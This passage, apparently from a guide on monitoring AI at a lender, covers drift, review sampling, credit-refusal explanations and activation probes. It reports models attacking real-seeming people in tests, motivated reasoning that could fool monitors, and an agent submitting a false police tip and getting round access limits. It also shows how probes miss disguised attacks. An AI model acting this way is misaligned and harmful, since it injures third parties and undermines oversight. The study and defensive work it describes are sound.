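3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program invented the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the task.

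With about four edits, Mythos 5's answers usually described an attack as harmful and outside the task. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 31%. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where their own answers stated that an attack would harm real people.

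The lender therefore has to test its assistant in long, difficult conversations instead of relying on what the assistant says it would do. The assistant might explain the rules on payment holidays correctly and still break them 20 messages into such a conversation.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

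| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | It wrote that its tool results were fake in 89% of runs |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | It often reached its context limit before finishing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | It wrote that its tool results were fake in 24% of runs |
| Opus 5 | 1% | It reasoned about being in an alignment test more often than Mythos 5 |
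| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | The same |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | The same |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles |

A test may overstate the danger if the model believes its tools are fake and attacks more readily than it would in real use, or understate it if the model suspects it is being examined and holds back. Mythos 5 voiced that suspicion in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models voiced it far more often and attacked far less, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. By the formula above, 300 runs without an attack would put the upper limit on the attack rate at 1%, but only for situations that the model treats like the test. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, so some researchers look for signs of recognition in its activations.

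The lender can make its own tests harder to recognise as tests. It can base them on real messages with the personal details changed, keep the spelling mistakes, and send them through the same software that customers use. Then it can compare the results with a random sample of live replies. If staff find faults in 0.1% of test replies and 0.6% of live ones, the tests understate the fault rate in use, whatever the reason.

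### What to log

To make that comparison, the lender needs records of what both systems do in use, and of what happens afterwards:

| Event | What to record | How the lender can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The credit model scores an application | Inputs, score, threshold and file hashes | To reproduce the score and detect drift |
| Staff overrule a score | Who did so and why | To notice a fault before borrowers default |
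| A borrower repays or falls 90 days behind | Date and amount, linked to the original score | To check the model's predictions |
| The assistant replies | Full conversation, documents it read, model and prompt versions | To investigate complaints |
| The assistant tries to use a tool | The request and the result, even if the software refused it | To find actions it should not have attempted |
| A customer complains, asks for a person or writes again within a day | A link to the earlier reply | To find bad replies that looked acceptable |

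These records contain personal and financial details, so the lender also has to decide who may read them and when to delete them.

### Measuring drift

Drift is a change over time in the cases a model receives or in how those cases turn out. Lenders often measure changes in their applicants with the population stability index (PSI). They divide applicants into bands and compare the share in each band now, aᵢ, with the share when they approved the model, eᵢ:

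PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

The lender might calculate it for debts as a share of income:

| Debts as a share of income | At approval | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 40% | 25% | 0.071 |
| 20–40% | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| 40–60% | 20% | 28% | 0.027 |
| Above 60% | 5% | 12% | 0.061 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.159 |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as a small change and one above 0.25 as a large one, so this result is worth investigating. With 1,000 applicants this month, chance alone would produce a PSI of only about 0.003. But a branch with 30 applicants would average about 0.1 by chance, so the lender should not apply the same rule to every branch.

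The PSI shows that applicants have changed, but not whether the model's predictions are still accurate. The model may predict just as well for people with high debts. Its predictions may also become wrong while the PSI stays at zero, for instance if a large employer closes and borrowers who look the same on paper start to default. To check the model's accuracy, the lender has to compare predictions with results. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers an average default risk of 5%, about 50 should default. If 71 do, the difference is about three standard deviations, too large to dismiss as chance if the defaults are independent. Defaults are not independent in a recession, because many people lose their jobs at once. The lender also has to wait at least 90 days before any loan counts as a default.

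### Choosing replies for people to read

Staff can judge a reply from the assistant immediately, but they cannot read all 2 million. If they read only complaints, they will miss customers who believed a wrong answer, while a random sample alone will include few of the conversations in which a bad reply does the most harm.

The lender can sample the two kinds of conversation at different rates. Suppose 5% of messages are about missed payments, and each month staff read 1,000 replies to those and 1,000 replies to all other messages, choosing at random within each group. They find 30 bad replies in the first group and five in the second. Simply adding the results would give 35 in 2,000, or 1.75%. But missed payments make up half of the sample and only 5% of the messages, so the correct estimate is

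0.05 × 3% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 0.625%,

or 12,500 bad replies a year.

Reviewers also miss faults, so the lender can test them by adding 50 replies that it knows to be bad to the pile. If staff catch 40, they are finding about 80% of such faults, and the estimate should rise to about 15,600 to account for those they miss. The planted replies should resemble the faults that occur in practice, because obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look more reliable than they are.

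### When to roll back

The lender should decide on its limits before a release, when nobody is yet defending the new version. For some faults, such as showing one customer another customer's balance, a single case is enough reason to switch the assistant off. Staff should then answer messages until the lender finds the cause.

For more ordinary faults, the lender can set a threshold. If 30 in 1,000 replies to messages about missed payments are normally bad, chance would produce 45 or more bad replies in fewer than 1% of samples of 1,000. The lender could read 1,000 such replies in the week after a change and restore the old version if 45 or more are bad. It should also act on a smaller rise if all the new faults are of the same kind, such as leaving out the late fee.

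Rolling back does not help with drift. If the lender's applicants have changed, the previous credit model will face the same applicants and may do worse. The lender could instead have staff review applications from the affected group while it gathers newer data. A rollback also requires an earlier version, which the supplier of the rented model may no longer offer. It helps to have a partial remedy ready to use while a full rollback is under way, as OpenAI's quick change to GPT-4o's system prompt shows.

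### What written reasoning adds

The reasoning that a language model writes before it replies can reveal errors that are not visible in the reply. In the UK institute's tests, for example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers who use such assistants also write these files. Järviniemi and colleagues consider the written reasoning crucial to understanding the incident.

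But a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

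The UK institute's 2026 replays offer related evidence, though they measured something different. Of the runs in which a model attacked, only 11–57%, depending on the model, included reasoning about possible harm to real people. In the rest, the model may have ignored the harm or considered it without writing about it.

Detailed reasoning can also mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments and counted how often they appeared in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them most often. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, but acknowledge that their evidence about its cause in training is indirect. Such reasoning can also defeat automated monitoring. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor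 would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify its actions.

Operators may not get the model's full reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* says that the model returns a summary once its reasoning passes a certain length, and that developers who want the full text must contact the sales team. The lender should log whatever it receives and use it for ideas to test. If the assistant refuses to waive a fee and its reasoning cites an expired policy, the lender can remove that document and rerun the conversation several times. If the refusals stop, the document probably caused them, but if they continue, the reasoning pointed to the wrong cause.

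### Complete logs and late discoveries

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

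Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

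An operator can have records without knowing what is in them. Anthropic had the same problem with several more serious incidents, in which Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It noticed the omission in August, while gathering records for the independent evaluator METR, and found a fourth case from January.

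Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The UK institute has also searched about 40,000 of its old transcripts for behaviour it had missed. In August 2026, METR published its own investigation into how OpenAI's agents had behaved and reasoned during an evaluation.

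Searching old records can show how far a problem spread, but by then the model has already acted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier used in internal tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The lender can calculate how long its reviews would take to find a fault. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong complaints address in one reply out of 10,000 to customers who have not missed a payment. Staff read 1,000 of these replies a month, so they would take ten months on average to see an example. By then, about 160 customers would have received the wrong address. A simple rule that compares every address in a reply with the correct one would catch the first error before the lender sent the reply.

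## Explaining a single decision to the person affected

Error rates and drift statistics describe thousands of cases, but an applicant refused a loan wants to know about her own. She might ask which facts counted against her, what would have got her the loan, or whether the refusal was justified. The lender can answer the first two questions by rerunning its credit model with altered inputs. The answer to the third also depends on whether her records are correct, the model's inputs predict repayment, and the law permits their use.

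The lender could read each field's contribution directly from an additive model. Suppose the lender instead uses boosted trees, in which the effect of one field can depend on the others. In this simplified example, the model uses only three yes-or-no fields, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%.

| What the application shows | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None of the three problems | 1% |
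| Missed payment in the past year | 4% |
| Debts above half of income | 5% |
| Two years or less in current job | 2% |
| Missed payment and high debts | 12% |
| Missed payment and short time in job | 9% |
| High debts and short time in job | 6% |
| All three | 17% |

The applicant has all three problems.

### Sharing out the score with Shapley values

To measure how much each fact counted, the lender needs someone to compare her with. It might choose a reference applicant with none of the three problems, whose risk is 1%, which leaves 16 points to explain. The lender can turn the reference applicant into the real one by changing one field at a time and noting how much the risk rises, but each rise depends on the order of the changes. The missed payment adds 3 points if it comes first and 11 if it comes last.

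In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains of a group among its members, which was to average each member's contribution over every possible order. Applied to a model, the Shapley value of field j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of fields, and S runs through every set of fields that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the model's output when the fields in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the fields in S come before j.

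| Order of changes | Missed payment | High debts | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, debts, job | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Payment, job, debts | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Debts, payment, job | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Debts, job, payment | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Job, payment, debts | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Job, debts, payment | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The three values add up to exactly 16 points. A model with 20 fields has about a million combinations to evaluate, so software usually samples them or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

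### How the reference and related fields change the answer

Another sensible reference is someone who barely qualified for a loan, such as a borrower with a missed payment and a short time in the job, whose risk is 9%. The applicant differs from that borrower only in her debts, so debts get all 8 points of the difference and the missed payment gets none. If the lender gives the two references equal weight, debts get 7 points, the missed payment 3.5 and the job 1.5.

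*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses a weighted average of this kind to find reasons for refusals. It cautions that the values can add up to an exact total, and so account for the chosen comparison, even when that comparison is inappropriate.

The main reason can also depend on how the lender groups related fields. Suppose the model has two debt fields, total debts and monthly repayments, and treats debts as high only if both are high. If the lender changes the two fields together, as one block, the missed payment still gets 7 points and debts get 6. If it calculates a value for each field and then adds the two, debts get 6.67 points and the missed payment gets 6.33, so debts become the main reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* notes more generally that a block's value need not equal the sum of its fields' values. A block can also be too vague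 for a letter, since a high value for card borrowing could reflect a large balance or a low credit limit.

Changing fields separately can also create applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job. One remedy is to fill in the unknown fields with values typical of people who share the known ones. But this can attribute part of the predicted risk to a field the model never uses. Suppose a model uses only missed payments, and predicts a risk of 12% for people who have one and 2% for everyone else. Half of all applicants have a missed payment, so the average risk is 7%, but 80% of renters have one, so their average is 10%. A renter with a missed payment is 5 percentage points above the overall average, and this method attributes 3.5 of those points to the missed payment and 1.5 to renting. A lender that gave renting as a reason would be describing a pattern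 among its applicants that the model did not use.

### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have led to a different decision. Software usually looks for the smallest one:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 10%,

where x is the real application, x′ the altered one and f the model. According to the table of risks, the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment (6%) or with lower debts (9%). A longer time in her job would have left her at 12%.

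Both successful changes are valid, and so are several combinations. The model does not determine which is smallest, because that depends on how the lender compares a missed payment with, say, $6,000 of debt.

She can act on only one of them today. She cannot undo the missed payment, although it will stop counting once it is a year old. A search that treats every field as adjustable might return a change that is impossible, such as lowering an applicant's age by ten years. The lender can prevent this by fixing some fields and letting others, such as time in a job, change in only one direction. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) lists DiCE and FACE among the methods aimed at recourse, meaning how a person can obtain a different outcome.

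Advice can mislead even when the person is able to follow it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example from a decision tree trained on German credit data. The suggested change works only if the applicant does not open a checking account and keeps savings above 100 Deutschmarks. An applicant who followed the advice but also opened an account could be refused again, so the paper proposes stating such conditions alongside the advice.

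A counterfactual also describes the model rather than the applicant's ability to repay. If she paid off her cards with an undeclared loan from a relative, the model's estimate of her default risk would fall even though she still owed the same amount.

### How far to trust an explanation

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on data that included German credit records. The methods often differed on which features mattered most, and data scientists tended to choose among them by rules of thumb.

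Testing the explanations does not necessarily settle the matter. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three established tests can each contradict the others about which of two explanations better reflects a model's behaviour. The refused applicant's case produces the same conflict:

- **Sufficiency** asks how much of the result remains if only the stated reason is present. High debts alone give a risk of 5% and a missed payment alone gives 4%, so debts are the better explanation.
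- **Comprehensiveness** asks how much the result changes without the stated reason. Removing the missed payment lowers the risk from 17% to 6%, while removing the high debts lowers it only to 9%, so the missed payment is better.
- **Infidelity** compares the changes an explanation predicts with those that occur. If the lender removes one problem at a time, the Shapley values predict falls of 7, 6 and 3 points, but the real falls are 11, 8 and 5. A list of 11, 8 and 5 would score perfectly, yet it adds up to 24 points when there are only 16 to explain.

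Shanklin and colleagues argue that calling an explanation "faithful" does not specify what it claims about the model, and that the setting should decide which test to use. They examined a US bank's procedure for choosing reasons by average Shapley value, and found that the purpose of a refusal notice justifies some of the procedure's choices but does not settle others. If the lender's letter implies that the applicant would have got a loan with lower debts, the relevant test is to lower the debts in the application data and rerun the model.

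Experiments on whether explanations improve people's judgement are discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

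These participants were using a model to make decisions, so the results are more relevant to the lender's reviewers than to its applicants. An applicant knows her own history and has a strong reason to look for mistakes. If the credit bureau has confused her with someone of the same name who missed a payment, even an approximate explanation that mentions the payment lets her spot and challenge the error, whether the method gave that payment 7 points or 3.5.

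This defence is weaker when a model uses 200 fields and the letter lists four, because the mistake may be in a field the letter leaves out. Showing applicants the data would help more. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data AI used to deny them a loan and to let them correct mistakes.

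### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, the applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear. It does not fix the number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

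The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The rule therefore does not require the lender to understand the model's internal workings, but the lender needs a reliable way to identify those factors.

Under the commentary, lenders can use several methods. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another compares it with the average among all applicants. Choosing between them is much like choosing between two Shapley references, and can change the main reason in the same way. Both methods also require a separate score for each factor, as in a scorecard. With boosted trees, the lender first has to decide how to divide the total score among the factors.

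In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued circulars on credit refusals by complex algorithms and on the use of its sample forms. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but this did not repeal Regulation B. A copy of the rules that CustomsMobile last checked on 24 August 2026 still warns lenders against ticking the closest reason on a form if it is not the real one. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

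If the missed payment came from a credit report, the lender must disclose that it used outside information, in addition to giving its reasons. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a borrower's rights over a rental record depend on how the lender obtained it. It also reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. A truthful list of reasons would not necessarily reveal that they had.

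### The right to an explanation in the European Union

An Austrian woman, known in court as CK, could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, the company sent her a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. It refused to reveal more, citing trade secrets.

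In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough for her to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and a company cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does.

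A company that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets take priority. The lender can meet this standard without mechanistic understanding if it can show which data it used and how changes to that data affect the score. A clear description of a simpler procedure that the model does not follow would not be enough.

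Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, even when a person makes the final decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not have to describe how the model works internally.

The GDPR right already applies, but applicants probably cannot rely on Article 86 against a lender before 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules it depends on begin to apply to credit scoring. That guide gives 2 August 2026 as the date of application, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable that day. Even after December 2027, under the amending law published by the Council of the European Union (2026), the Act covers a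 private lender's existing credit model only if its design changes significantly.

### When a language model writes the explanation

The lender might paste the application into its rented language model and ask why the credit model refused it. The reply could sound convincing but be wrong, because the language model did not perform the calculation. It might give low income as the reason, though income is not one of the three fields.

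If the language model had made the decision itself, its explanation would still be newly generated text, and written reasoning often omits what influenced an answer. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple score with a chatbot in an invented clinic. The score adds one point for a raised level of troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, so staff know exactly how a new test result will affect it. The chatbot gives plausible reasons for its recommendation, but when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it answers that this depends on the overall picture.

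Like other written reasoning, such an explanation only gives the lender ideas to test by rerunning the decision. A language model is more useful for turning reasons the lender has already calculated into plain English, as long as software or staff check that it has not added others.

### A letter the lender can defend

In this model, each of the three problems raises the risk whatever the other two fields contain. The lender can therefore state that all three counted against the applicant without choosing a reference. It should not write that the missed payment "caused 7 points" without naming the comparison. Nor should it write that her risk is 17%, because it does not know how people its staff used to refuse would have repaid. That is the model's estimate. The body of the letter, to which a US lender would add the required legal notices, might read:

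> We have refused your application of 3 March. Our credit model estimated your risk of default at 17%, and we refuse applications above 10%. The model used three facts, each of which raised the estimate: a missed payment in the past year, debts above half your income, and two years or less in your current job. The missed payment comes from your credit bureau record, and the other facts come from your application. If your debts had been half your income or less and nothing else had changed, the estimate would have been 9% and we would have approved the loan. A longer time in your job alone would not have been enough. We may change the model or the limit, so we cannot promise to approve a future application. If any of these facts is wrong, you can send us the correct information, and in any case you can ask a member of staff to review the decision.

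## Reading a model's internal activations

The lender can defend its refusal letter without looking inside the credit model, because it can rerun the model with altered inputs. Reruns may not settle some questions about the lender's language model, such as whether it behaves well in tests only because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers look for evidence of this in the language model's activations.

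A model's answers about its own activations may be worthless, though asking takes less work than reading the activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open-weight models in some runs, left them alone in others, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guesses, with an AUC of 0.5007. A small classifier that read the same activations told altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. These models had at most 15 billion weights, and Ferrara cites earlier work in which a larger model sometimes noticed such changes.

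### Who can read the activations

Reading activations requires control of the software that runs the model. The lender rents its model through an API that returns only text and perhaps next-word probabilities, so it depends on what the supplier publishes about the model's internals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a chapter on the model's internals, which covers signs that the model recognised it was being tested without saying so.

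The lender could read all of a model's activations if it ran an open-weight model on its own servers, but it would need suitable software. Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that existing tools for reading activations are made for offline research and do not run inside the programs that handle live traffic. Khatri's open-source library runs inside those programs. It can check the activations before each new token and stop a reply midway, or work in the background so that customers don't wait.

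An operator can also keep the rented model and pass each message through a second, small open-weight model, known as a sidecar. The sidecar's activations can help classify the message, but they reveal nothing about what the rented model computes. The Japanese online retailer Rakuten uses a sidecar to detect personal data, according to Goodfire, the company that worked with it. Goodfire reports a score of 96% for using the sidecar's activations and 51% for prompting the same model. It says the method costs 10 to 500 times less than having a language model judge the text.

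### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations the model has already computed, so it adds little computation. In 2025, Anthropic reported that simple probes detected attempts to get around a model's safety training about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each token a score and averages the scores:

p = σ(b + (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

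- **xⱼ** is the list of activations for token j at one layer, and n is the number of tokens.
- **w** is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results gives the token's score, w·xⱼ.
- **b** is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability, p.

Training chooses w and b to match labelled examples. The operator then sets a threshold for p above which the probe raises an alarm.

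Good labels are hard to get because the messages an operator most wants to detect are rare. Probe builders therefore almost always ask a language model to write examples, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026). Experts or a language model can also label real messages. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues used a language model to divide conversations into passages and label more than a million of them as harmful or harmless. The model left a passage unlabelled if the answers to a fixed series of questions did not settle whether it was harmful.

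The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data, while a language model that read the text detected 72.7%. Both figures may be somewhat too high. The same automated judge labelled the training and test data, so the probe was marked correct when it repeated the judge's mistakes. The test also left out the unlabelled passages, which were probably the hardest.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that Google DeepMind used when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Averaging scores over tokens was a serious weakness in long messages. Suppose the bias b is −3, each token in a ten-token harmful passage scores 8, and all other tokens score 0. In a 20-token message the average is 4, so the probability p is 73%. In a 2,000-token message the average is 0.04, and p falls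 to 5%. In the Gemini tests, a linear probe of this kind missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues instead chose a probe that scores ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest score. This prevents dilution, but such a probe has more chances to raise a false alarm on a long text. One design that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens wrongly flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The table compares the chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read and judged the prompts.

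| Prompts | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model disguised as a story | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

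The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It did about as well on direct attacks and much worse on disguised ones. An operator should therefore test a probe on messages from people trying to evade it, because a good average score can hide this weakness.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the lender trains a probe to find messages from fraudsters posing as customers. The probe catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages. If one message in 10,000 comes from a fraudster, a year's results look like this:

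| Sender | Messages | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 200 | 198 |
| Genuine customers | 1,999,800 | 19,998 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 20,196 |

Only about 1% of the alarms are right. In general, the share of correct alarms is

r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f),

where r is the share of messages that are bad, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When bad messages are this rare, f matters far more than d. Catching every fraudster would add two correct alarms a year, while lowering f to 0.1% would remove about 18,000 false ones. Kramár and colleagues reflected this when they set their thresholds, giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as missed attacks.

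The lender could still find such a probe useful. It would raise about 55 alarms a day, and staff who spent a minute on each could check them all in under an hour. But if the probe blocked messages automatically, it would turn away genuine customers about 20,000 times a year to stop 198 messages from fraudsters.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Kramár and colleagues sent the 8% of prompts on which their probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two together made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's production system, which also starts with a linear probe and follows it with a more elaborate classifier. If the lender's second check flags 95% of the fraudsters and 1% of the genuine customers that reach it, about 188 correct alarms and 200 false ones remain. This assumes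 that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and many more false alarms would remain if, for example, both reacted to the word "urgent".

The lender also has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic. At the same threshold, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in their main test but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. By the 3/n rule, the lender would need about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.01%.

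### When the output already contains the information

Before training a probe, the lender should check whether the model's output provides the same information. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (September 2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether the conclusion followed from the premises in each of 1,200 logic problems. It did in half of them, and the model answered yes every time, so it scored exactly 50%. A linear probe on the model's activations, however, separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964.

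This looks like hidden knowledge, but most of it was visible in the scores that the model gave to the two possible answers:

margin = score of "yes" − score of "no"

The model outputs "yes" whenever the margin is above zero, which it was for all 1,200 problems. The margin was usually higher for the valid conclusions, and moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9, a value Villuri and colleagues fitted on other problems, raised accuracy to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect.

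The probe still did better than the margin, but by only 0.076 in AUC, and by only 0.008 in a model with 8 billion weights. When models wrote out their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, including its length and format, predicted correctness about as well as probes or better. The tasks were artificial and the models small, so the results may not hold for a large commercial model. But checking the margin takes almost no extra work if an API returns next-word probabilities. A better threshold might also have raised Goodfire's 51% for asking the sidecar model.

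### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A probe can find only the property someone trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helps researchers look for properties nobody has specified. It is a small network that rewrites an activation, h, as a weighted sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

Each d is a feature, a direction in the space of activations, and each a is its strength. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding h accurately while keeping most strengths at zero. For each token, the SAE produces a list of active features. To name a feature, a person or another model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and proposes a label, such as "deadlines".

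That label may be wrong, and the dictionary may lack the feature an investigator needs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate a model that Anthropic had deliberately given a hidden motive. The SAE had features for behaviors that resulted from the motive, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but the agents found none for the motive itself.

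An attribution graph shows how features contributed to a single output. Its nodes are features, and its arrows estimate how strongly each feature influenced another or the output. The software calculates these estimates from gradients with respect to features instead of weights. A trained researcher has to interpret the graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use one to check a result but give no failure rate for the method, so their work does not show how far to trust a graph on its own.

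### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into ordinary text. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and released trained NLAs for several open models along with the training code. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under investigation:

- **The verbalizer** receives a fixed prompt with the activation, h, in place of one token. It writes an explanation, z, which is a few short paragraphs.
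- **The reconstructor** reads only z and produces an activation, ĥ. It keeps the original model's layers up to the one that h came from.

Training tries to make ĥ as close as possible to h. The loss is the squared distance between them, averaged over many activations:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the mean activation, h̄:

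FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the mean activation is 0.2 and 0.6. Guessing the mean gives an error of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. If the reconstructor returns 0.8 and 0.7, the error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. If all activations gave these errors, the FVE would be 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

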